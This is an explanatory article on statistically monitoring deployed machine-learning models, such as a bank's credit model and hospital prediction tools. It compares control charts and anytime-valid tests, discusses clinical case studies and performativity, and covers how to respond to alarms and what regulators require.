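A change can be statistically clear but too small to act on. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (Heinrichs, 2023) therefore tests whether a model's quality has moved more than a tolerance Δ from its baseline. The method smooths the measured quality over time and raises an alarm when the smoothed value differs from the baseline by more than Δ plus a margin for random error. The margin allows for correlation between neighbouring measurements.

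Repeated t-tests without a correction raised a false alarm in about 80% of 1,000 simulated runs with constant quality. Heinrichs's main method stayed below the intended 5%. In tests with trained models, however, t-tests with a simple correction for repetition did about as well. The 5% limit is approximate and covers a fixed monitoring period. To monitor without an end date, the method would have to give later times less weight, which would make it less sensitive to late changes.

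Heinrichs thinks an unexplained improvement should raise an alarm, while Podkopaev and Ramdas treat any decrease in risk as harmless. For the bank, an unexplained improvement is worth investigating, like a low alarm on its p-chart, but is not a reason to retrain the model.

A tolerance also delays the detection of changes just beyond it. Suppose the bank accepts error rates up to 12% and tunes its CUSUM to distinguish 12% from 15%. If the chart is set to give one false alarm per 69,000 predictions at a 12% error rate, it will need about 1,150 predictions to detect a rise to 15%, instead of 460. The tolerance should therefore be based on the cost of the extra errors, not on a wish for fewer alarms.

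### What does the stronger guarantee cost?

The next table compares approximate delays in detecting a rise from 10% to 15% after a stable year. The fourth method starts a new bet at every prediction, with the shrinking stakes that Bhattacharyya and Ramdas suggest.

| Method | False alarms while the error rate is 10% | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, h = 6.5 | one per 343 days on average | 2.3 |
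| E-detector (sum), limit 69,000 | at most one per 345 days on average | 2.5 |
| CUSUM, h = 11.1 | 5% chance within five years | 4.2 |
| New bets with shrinking stakes | at most 5% chance ever | 8 |
| One bet from the first day | at most 5% chance ever | 326 |

With shrinking stakes, the delay grows with the logarithm of the stable period, so it would still be about nine days after ten stable years. The bank also waits 90 days for outcomes, so the permanent bound would lengthen its total delay from about 92 days to about 98.

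These figures assume that the unchanged model's error rate is no higher than 10%, the highest acceptable rate. If it is 11%, the bets favour the gambler and the 5% bound on the chance of a false alarm no longer holds. The upper bound in Podkopaev and Ramdas's method protects against this mistake but makes small increases in the error rate harder to detect.

ARL0 is the more useful guarantee when staff can investigate an occasional false alarm and restart the chart, but it doesn't rule out early false alarms. A method that raises a false alarm on the first day half the time and otherwise after two years has an ARL0 of about a year. E-detectors based on the sum offer more protection. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that, for these methods, the chance of a false alarm within m observations is at most m divided by the guaranteed ARL0.

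Bounding the chance of ever raising a false alarm is worth the extra delay when an alarm leads to something expensive, such as withdrawing a medical device. It also helps when a company monitors many models. With 100 models and an ARL0 of one year for each, the company should expect about 100 false alarms a year. With a 5% bound for each, it should expect at most five in total, however long it monitors them. But if it restarts a test after a false alarm, the new test has its own chance of up to 5% of raising another.

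## How have these charts worked on real models, and what should follow an alarm?

Most tests of control charts on models use simulated streams or old records, like the credit-card data used to test the score chart. Reports from models in daily use are rarer. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic papers, company pages and other sources on live systems. Of the 78 that present a method or tool, 45 give no formal evaluation, 24 report tests on stored data or in controlled settings, and nine report an evaluation in live use.

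The review doesn't show how common control charts are, because its list of nine detection techniques has no entry for them. A p-chart might count as threshold detection and a CUSUM as a statistical test. The review found that software does most of the detecting and alerting, while people do most of the investigating. The most common difficulty was finding the root cause of a problem, reported in 31 sources, and 15 reported poor alerts or badly chosen thresholds.

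### A blood-culture model whose charts stayed within limits

Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, followed a model that predicts whether a blood culture taken in an emergency department will be positive. Many cultures come back negative, and the model is meant to identify patients who don't need the test. The model ran for a year from October 2021 at Amsterdam's university hospital and covered 3,035 visits. Doctors couldn't see the predictions, so the predictions couldn't affect the outcomes.

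The researchers put three monthly measures on individuals charts: the AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve (another measure of how well a model ranks patients) and the Brier score (the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome). No point fell outside the limits. The AUC averaged 0.78, compared with 0.75 to 0.81 in earlier tests. However, the share of patients admitted to hospital fell during the year and went outside its limits. The researchers attribute the fall largely to changing practice as the COVID-19 pandemic eased. A hospital that charted only the admission rate might have retrained the model even though its performance showed no sign of getting worse.

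The charts could have missed a moderate decline, however. An average month had about 253 visits and 34 positive cultures, and an AUC based on so few positives has a standard error of about 0.05. Three-standard-deviation limits would therefore be at roughly 0.63 and 0.93. If the true AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.73, the chart would take an average of 44 months to signal, and the study lasted 12. The monthly values did range from 0.68 to 0.86. (The paper gives their standard deviation as 0.02, but twelve values with that range must have a standard deviation of at least 0.037.)

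Schinkel and colleagues also take the Brier score of 0.10 as a sign of good calibration, but the score is low mostly because positive cultures are rare. A model that gave every patient the average risk, 13.4%, would score 0.116. Calibration therefore needs a separate check.

Monitoring will become harder if doctors start using the model. They will order fewer cultures for patients with a low predicted risk, so fewer of those predictions can be checked.

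### What did Mayo Clinic's charts find?

Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe how Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Many outline organs or process images, and checking every result would take too much expert time. The team instead charts how often each algorithm runs and, for some, how often radiologists accept, reject or send back its output. It sets the limits for these counts using data from before the current calendar year.

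Two algorithms' weekly counts dropped to zero. One, which traces nerve fibres in brain scans, had stopped receiving images because someone had changed their description, so the team updated the routing rules. A change in the technical architecture had cut off the other, which outlines the prostate for radiotherapy. The team retired that algorithm because another model already did the same job. A third chart showed an unexpected peak in radiologists' interactions with a body-composition algorithm. A new user had been clicking on its results by mistake, so the team improved the user training material.

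These alarms were useful, but run counts don't measure accuracy. A weekly email with the counts had also shown the two drops to zero, so the control limits may have added little. For the least-used algorithms, a count chart couldn't have signaled a drop. Three of the 17 run only three or four times a week on average. If runs arrive independently, the standard deviation of a count is the square root of its mean, so the lower limit for a mean of 4 is 4 − 3 × 2 = −2, and a count can't fall below that. Counting consecutive empty weeks is simpler and works better for these algorithms. When the mean is 4, one empty week has a probability of about 2%, and two in a row about 0.03%.

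The programme also shows how a long average can hide a problem. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck failed more and more often during 2024, but the running average of its failure rate stayed below 5%. An annual review traced the failures to large images and thin slices, which came mostly from a new type of scanner. Staff needed a median of 44 minutes to prepare a case without the algorithm's output and 19 minutes with it. The team stopped sending such images to the algorithm and began work on a new model.

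A different team at Mayo Clinic monitors Control Tower, a model that predicts which inpatients will need palliative care. Faust, Wilson and colleagues explain in *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* that the team had no outcome data when it built its monitoring system, so it tracks the predicted probabilities and the model's 126 inputs. Four people take month-long turns checking the system every Monday and Thursday. Each check takes five to ten minutes if nothing is wrong.

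The system marks an input red if a statistical test finds a shift from the training data with a p-value below 0.05. With 126 inputs, about six would be red at any time even if nothing had changed. The team ranks inputs by their importance to the model and discusses shifts by email before acting. Faust and colleagues suggest using control charts to agree in advance on how much drift is tolerable.

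Of the 14 logged errors they sampled, 13 involved databases, servers or software. The other was a gradual fall in recorded troponin tests, which measure heart damage. Doctors were still ordering the tests, but the hospital had adopted a new laboratory code that the model didn't recognise. The team solved the problem by linking the new code to the old input.

### When a correct prediction looks like an error

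Neither Mayo Clinic programme could simply have charted errors once people used the predictions, because a prediction can change the outcome used to judge it. Researchers call this performativity. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmission within 30 days. A high predicted risk may prompt a doctor to arrange a follow-up appointment, which may prevent the readmission.

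Suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 patients a month and the model flags 200 of them. Without follow-up, 60% of the flagged patients and 5% of the others would return. The model would make 80 errors among flagged patients and 40 among the rest, an error rate of 12%. Suppose also that follow-up halves a patient's risk of returning. The table shows what happens when doctors arrange follow-up for some of the flagged patients.

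| Flagged patients followed up | Flagged patients readmitted | Errors among flagged | Errors among others | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 120 | 80 | 40 | 12.0% |
| 80% | 72 | 128 | 40 | 16.8% |
| 40% | 96 | 104 | 40 | 14.4% |
| 40%, and the others' risk rises to 8% | 96 | 104 | 64 | 16.8% |

In the second row, the model is as good as before and has prevented 48 readmissions, but 48 more of its predictions count as wrong. A monthly p-chart with a baseline of 12% has an upper limit of 15.1%, so it would probably signal in the first month. Feng, Phillips and colleagues point out that the more effective such a system is, the faster its performance appears to decline.

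Collecting a new baseline after deployment doesn't solve the problem, because doctors' behaviour can change again. If they lose confidence in the model and follow up only 40% of flagged patients, the error rate falls and the model seems to improve. In the last row, the model has also become worse at recognising high-risk patients, but the error rate is the same as in the second row, so an error chart with its baseline at 16.8% would miss the decline.

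Performativity can also make a model look better than it is. Control Tower predicts palliative care consultations, and the palliative care staff see its scores. If a high score leads to a consultation that wouldn't otherwise have happened, the prediction becomes correct because someone acted on it.

### How can a hospital monitor a model that affects treatment?

One option is to chart only the patients who received no follow-up. In the second row of the table, this group has 16 errors among 40 flagged patients and 40 errors among 800 others. The combined error rate is 6.7%, far below the true 12%, because most high-risk patients are missing. Of the 40 flagged patients, however, 24 return, which matches the true rate of 60%.

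Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) build on this in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*. They prove that a hospital can chart untreated patients without correcting for who received treatment, provided it compares outcomes among patients with the same predicted risk and one of two assumptions holds. The first is that, among these patients, the choice of treatment is unrelated to what would happen without it. This fails if doctors choose the sickest flagged patients for follow-up, because the untreated patients might then have a 40% risk when the whole group's risk without treatment is 60%. The second assumption allows such a gap as long as it stays constant. If the group's risk falls from 60% to 50%, the observed rate among untreated patients falls from 40% to 30%, and the chart can still detect the change.

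In the researchers' simulations, the chart generally took longer to raise an alarm when doctors trusted the model more. Greater trust leaves fewer flagged patients untreated, with only four a month if doctors follow up 98% of them.

The hospital could also weight the untreated patients. When 80% of flagged patients get follow-up, each untreated patient counts as five, so 24 readmissions become 120 among 200 patients, again 60%. If 98% got follow-up, each untreated patient would count as 50, and a single readmission could move the chart sharply. In the simulations, a weighted chart never detected the change when trust was high, even though it used the true weights.

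Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues compare six CUSUM procedures, one for each combination of three criteria and two data sources. The criteria are based on the positive predictive value (the share of flagged patients who return, 60% without follow-up in the example), the negative predictive value (the share of unflagged patients who don't, 95%) and the predicted risks. The data come either from ordinary care, where doctors choose the treatment, or from a study that randomly assigns follow-up with known probabilities.

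| What the chart checks | Needed if treatment is random | Needed if doctors choose |
|---|---|---|
| Overall predictive values stay above a minimum | every patient could receive either treatment | the same, no hidden reasons for treatment, and a first phase to learn how doctors treat |
| Predictive values stay above a minimum in each chosen group | the same, plus a minimum for each group | the same as above, plus a minimum for each group |
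| Predicted risks are not too extreme for any kind of patient | no extra assumption | no hidden reasons for treatment |

"No hidden reasons" means that, among patients with the same recorded information, the choice of treatment is unrelated to risk. The last criterion needs no weights because it compares each outcome with the risk predicted for the treatment the patient received. If the predictions are within the tolerance for every kind of patient, they are also within it on average, whichever patients get each treatment.

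The researchers simulated twelve kinds of sudden change after 500 patients. Each chart had a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients. Among the charts that allowed for treatment, those that looked for overconfident predictions consistently detected the changes best, especially small ones and ones that affected few patients. They worked about equally well whether treatment was assigned at random or chosen by doctors.

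For the other charts, randomising treatment shortened the delay before an alarm when outcomes changed among patients with follow-up, but lengthened it when outcomes changed among patients without. This is because most patients in ordinary care received no follow-up, so randomisation moved more of them into the follow-up group.

A seventh chart did not account for performativity. It was the fastest when the change affected everyone, but mainly because the observed positive predictive value had already dropped when doctors started using the model. In other cases it was among the slowest.

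The researchers consider the overconfidence chart with ordinary-care data a reasonable choice for this model. It doesn't require an experiment or a first phase to study how doctors treat patients. However, its alarms are harder to interpret, and the model may need recalibration before monitoring starts. The simulated doctors also followed the model closely, while real doctors may know things about a patient that the record doesn't contain.

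Feng, Phillips and colleagues describe a more direct solution, which is to hide the predictions for a randomly chosen group of patients. This gives an unbiased error rate, but the hospital has to decide whether withholding a useful prediction is ethical. The chart also receives fewer outcomes. Hiding 10% of the predictions would leave it with 100 a month instead of 1,000.

### What should staff check first?

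An alarm doesn't show whether the model, the data or the outcomes have changed. Mayo Clinic's experience suggests starting with the data. Staff can check whether the number of predictions is normal, whether any input is missing more often than usual, and whether anyone has recently changed a code, form or piece of software. Feng, Phillips and colleagues recommend a cause-and-effect diagram, a standard tool in quality control, which groups possible causes into branches such as changes in patients, measurements and treatment. They also suggest that the monitoring team subscribe to the hospital's mailing lists to hear of policy changes in advance.

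The labels need a similar check. At the bank, someone could look up 50 of the recent errors in the original loan files. If ten of the borrowers recorded as missing a payment had actually paid, the problem is in the records. Staff should also confirm that the outcomes are complete and that the definition of a missed payment has not changed.

Faust and colleagues advise fixing such faults before considering retraining. Suppose a software update makes the bank's system record monthly income in the yearly income field. A model retrained on the new records might learn that a yearly income of 3,000 is normal, and it would then fail when someone repaired the field.

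People who rely on the model also need to know when something may be wrong. Control Tower's users see one of four coloured messages. Blue means normal operation, and green means a minor change in layout. Yellow means that performance may have dropped, for example because the scores are a day old, and that clinicians should judge for themselves whether to use the tool. Red means that they should not use it until the team has fixed a serious error.

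### When did the change begin?

Knowing when a change began helps staff connect an alarm with a cause. The last time the CUSUM was at zero gives a quick estimate of the start date. For a better estimate, the analyst can try every possible date and choose the one that best separates a period with a low error rate from one with a high rate. If the bank's error rate jumps from 10% to 15%, this estimate will usually be within two or three days of the true date once enough outcomes have arrived. For a rise to 12%, it may be off by two weeks. These figures assume independent errors and a sudden change. A gradual change, like the fall in troponin tests, has no single start date.

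Because the bank's labels arrive late, its alarm concerns predictions made about three months earlier. Staff should therefore look for events at that time, not in the past week.

Warning levels, like those in ECDD and DDM, are meant to mark the start of a change automatically. With its usual settings, though, ECDD saves very little data for retraining. At an error rate of 10% and an ARL0 of 400, the warning level is 0.268 and the alarm limit is 0.436. If the average is 0.10, one error raises it to 0.28. A correct prediction then lowers it to 0.224, below the warning level, so the algorithm discards what it has saved. Three errors in a row would instead raise the average to 0.28, 0.424 and then 0.539, triggering the alarm with only three cases saved.

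A few cases may be enough to restart a simple classifier that keeps learning from each new label, but they are far too few to refit the bank's model. DDM's warning would store about 450 cases in the earlier example, because its average reaches much further back. The bank doesn't need either method to store data, since it already keeps its loan records and can choose the training period after the investigation. For a fixed model, a warning level is more useful as a signal to take a closer look.

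### Recalibrate, retrain, roll back or do nothing?

If the data and labels are correct and the model has become worse, the smallest update that solves the problem is usually the safest. Feng, Phillips and colleagues distinguish three kinds of update: recalibration maps the model's scores to new probabilities, revision also uses some other variables, and refitting re-estimates the whole model. Larger updates can correct more complicated changes, but they need more data and are more likely to fit noise.

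The simplest recalibration changes only the intercept, which multiplies every borrower's odds by the same number. The earlier recession example shows what this can and can't fix.

| | True value | Old model | New intercept | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with high debt | 90% | 60% | 74% | 90% |
| Risk with a new job | 70% | 20% | 32% | 70% |
| Risk for everyone else | 2.5% | 5% | 9% | 2.5% |
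| Missed payments a day | 36 | 24 | 36 | 36 |
| Wrong predictions a day | | 20 | 20 | 12 |

Multiplying the predicted odds by about 1.9 corrects the total, so the bank's reserves would again be large enough. Five days of outcomes would be enough to estimate this factor to within about 20%. But changing only the intercept leaves the predicted risk for people with new jobs far too low and makes the estimates for most other borrowers worse. No borrower's predicted risk crosses 50%, so the number of wrong predictions stays the same. To get accurate risks for individual borrowers, the bank has to refit the model. That is easy with three parameters, but a model with 126 inputs would need much more data from after the change.

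Rolling back to an earlier version makes sense if the problem began when the bank released a new one. If borrowers have changed, the old version will probably have the same problem. Before switching, the bank can check whether it does by running the old version on recent cases with known outcomes.

Staff can also restrict what the model is used for, as the Mayo Clinic team did when it stopped sending large images to the artery algorithm. Sometimes the model needs no change, because the alarm may be false, the cause may have passed, or the input that shifted may have almost no influence on the predictions. Faust and colleagues recommend retraining when a loss of performance is large and lasting and no fault in the data explains it. They also consider routine retraining good practice if the team has time.

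Performativity makes retraining riskier. In the readmission example, 36% of flagged patients return when doctors follow up 80% of them. A model retrained on these outcomes, without information about follow-up, would learn that such patients have a 36% risk. If it flagged only patients with a risk above 50%, it would stop flagging them, doctors would stop arranging follow-up, and 60% would return. Feng, Phillips and colleagues mention a related problem in predictive policing. A model retrained on the crimes that police observe can keep sending officers to the same neighbourhoods, whatever the true crime rates.

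Before a new model replaces the old one, it should pass a test on cases not used to fit it, preferably more recent ones.

### Why does a retrained model need a new baseline?

The limits on an error chart are calculated from the old model's error rate, so they may not suit a retrained model. Suppose retraining reduces the bank's error rate to 6%, as in the recession example, but the bank keeps the old alarm level of 33 errors a day. If the new model's error rate later doubles to 12%, the chart will take an average of 27 days to signal. If the bank recalculates the alarm level from the 6% baseline, it falls to 23 errors a day and the average wait is 1.6 days. If retraining instead leaves the error rate at 12%, perhaps because borrowers have become harder to predict, the old chart will keep raising alarms even though the new model hasn't changed since its release.

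Changing the baseline without changing the model needs more caution. If the bank raises the baseline by one percentage point after each of five alarms, its error rate can rise from 10% to 15% while the latest chart is still in control. To prevent this, the bank can set a separate maximum error rate, based on what the errors cost, and leave it unchanged at every reset. After a false alarm, it should restart the chart with the old limits.

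For a model that updates every day, the analyst can record each prediction's error before the model learns from that case, and compare the errors with a fixed standard. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues use calibration as the standard, because the model's probabilities should continue to match the outcomes even if it becomes better at ranking patients.

In one set of simulations, updating the model interfered with monitoring it. After a small change, a continually updated model recalibrated quickly, which greatly delayed the alarm. It adapted too slowly to prevent an alarm after a large change. This is the desired behaviour if an alarm should mean that the updates can no longer keep up.

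The researchers also applied their chart to a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, using records of 2,434 patients in San Francisco. They trained a random forest on data up to May 2019, locked it and started monitoring in December 2019. The chart signaled in late 2020. Plausible causes include the pandemic, which had changed which patients had surgery, and a change in how the department gave anti-nausea medication. The chart raised no alarm for a version of the model that kept retraining, and that version's AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.59.

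This is only weak evidence that retraining prevented a decline. The researchers didn't start monitoring the updated model until October 2020, ten months after the locked one, so the two charts covered different periods. Each chart also had a 20% chance of a false alarm. With an AUC of 0.54, this model was barely better than guessing at telling patients apart.

An analyst can learn more about the cause of an alarm by running a frozen copy of the model beside the updated one. If only the frozen copy gets worse, conditions have changed and the updates are compensating. If only the updated model gets worse, a recent update is probably at fault and a rollback should help.

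According to Feng, Phillips and colleagues, a continually updated model may lose what it learned earlier if it is retrained only on recent data, or adapt too slowly if it is retrained on all the data.

### What do regulators ask for?

Whether a hospital may retrain a model depends partly on its regulator. In 2022, Feng, Phillips and colleagues wrote that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required approved algorithms to stay locked, although it was considering a procedure for planned changes. A law passed that December lets the agency authorise a plan for changes together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application. The FDA's guidance on these plans, finalised in December 2024, recommends describing the changes, their risks and how the manufacturer will test them.

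The FDA is less strict about monitoring. In 2021 it and other regulators published non-binding principles for good machine-learning practice, which include monitoring deployed models. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, write that FDA guidelines on medical software emphasise statistically valid monitoring of real-world performance. They also cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools for healthcare had a plan for surveillance after release. If that figure is right, the FDA can't have generally required such a plan for registration.

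European rules go further. Feng, Phillips and colleagues note that these rules already required medical device manufacturers to plan for changes and monitor their devices after release. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places a similar duty on providers of high-risk systems, including models that assess people's creditworthiness.

Dolin and colleagues argue that most monitoring in healthcare is manual, occasional and late, and that hospitals should replace it with tests that have known error rates. They propose testing first for a change in the data, and then for a fall in performance since release that exceeds a chosen tolerance. The second test would have been useful in Amsterdam, where the patients changed but the model's measured performance didn't. But if outcomes are available, a hospital has no reason to wait for a change in the data before testing performance.

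The proposed test compares two points in time, and false alarms would add up as hospitals repeated it. Dolin and colleagues mention sequential and anytime-valid methods as ways to control this. A CUSUM with a suitable limit would also meet their definition of statistical validity, as long as its baseline and assumptions about the data are sound.
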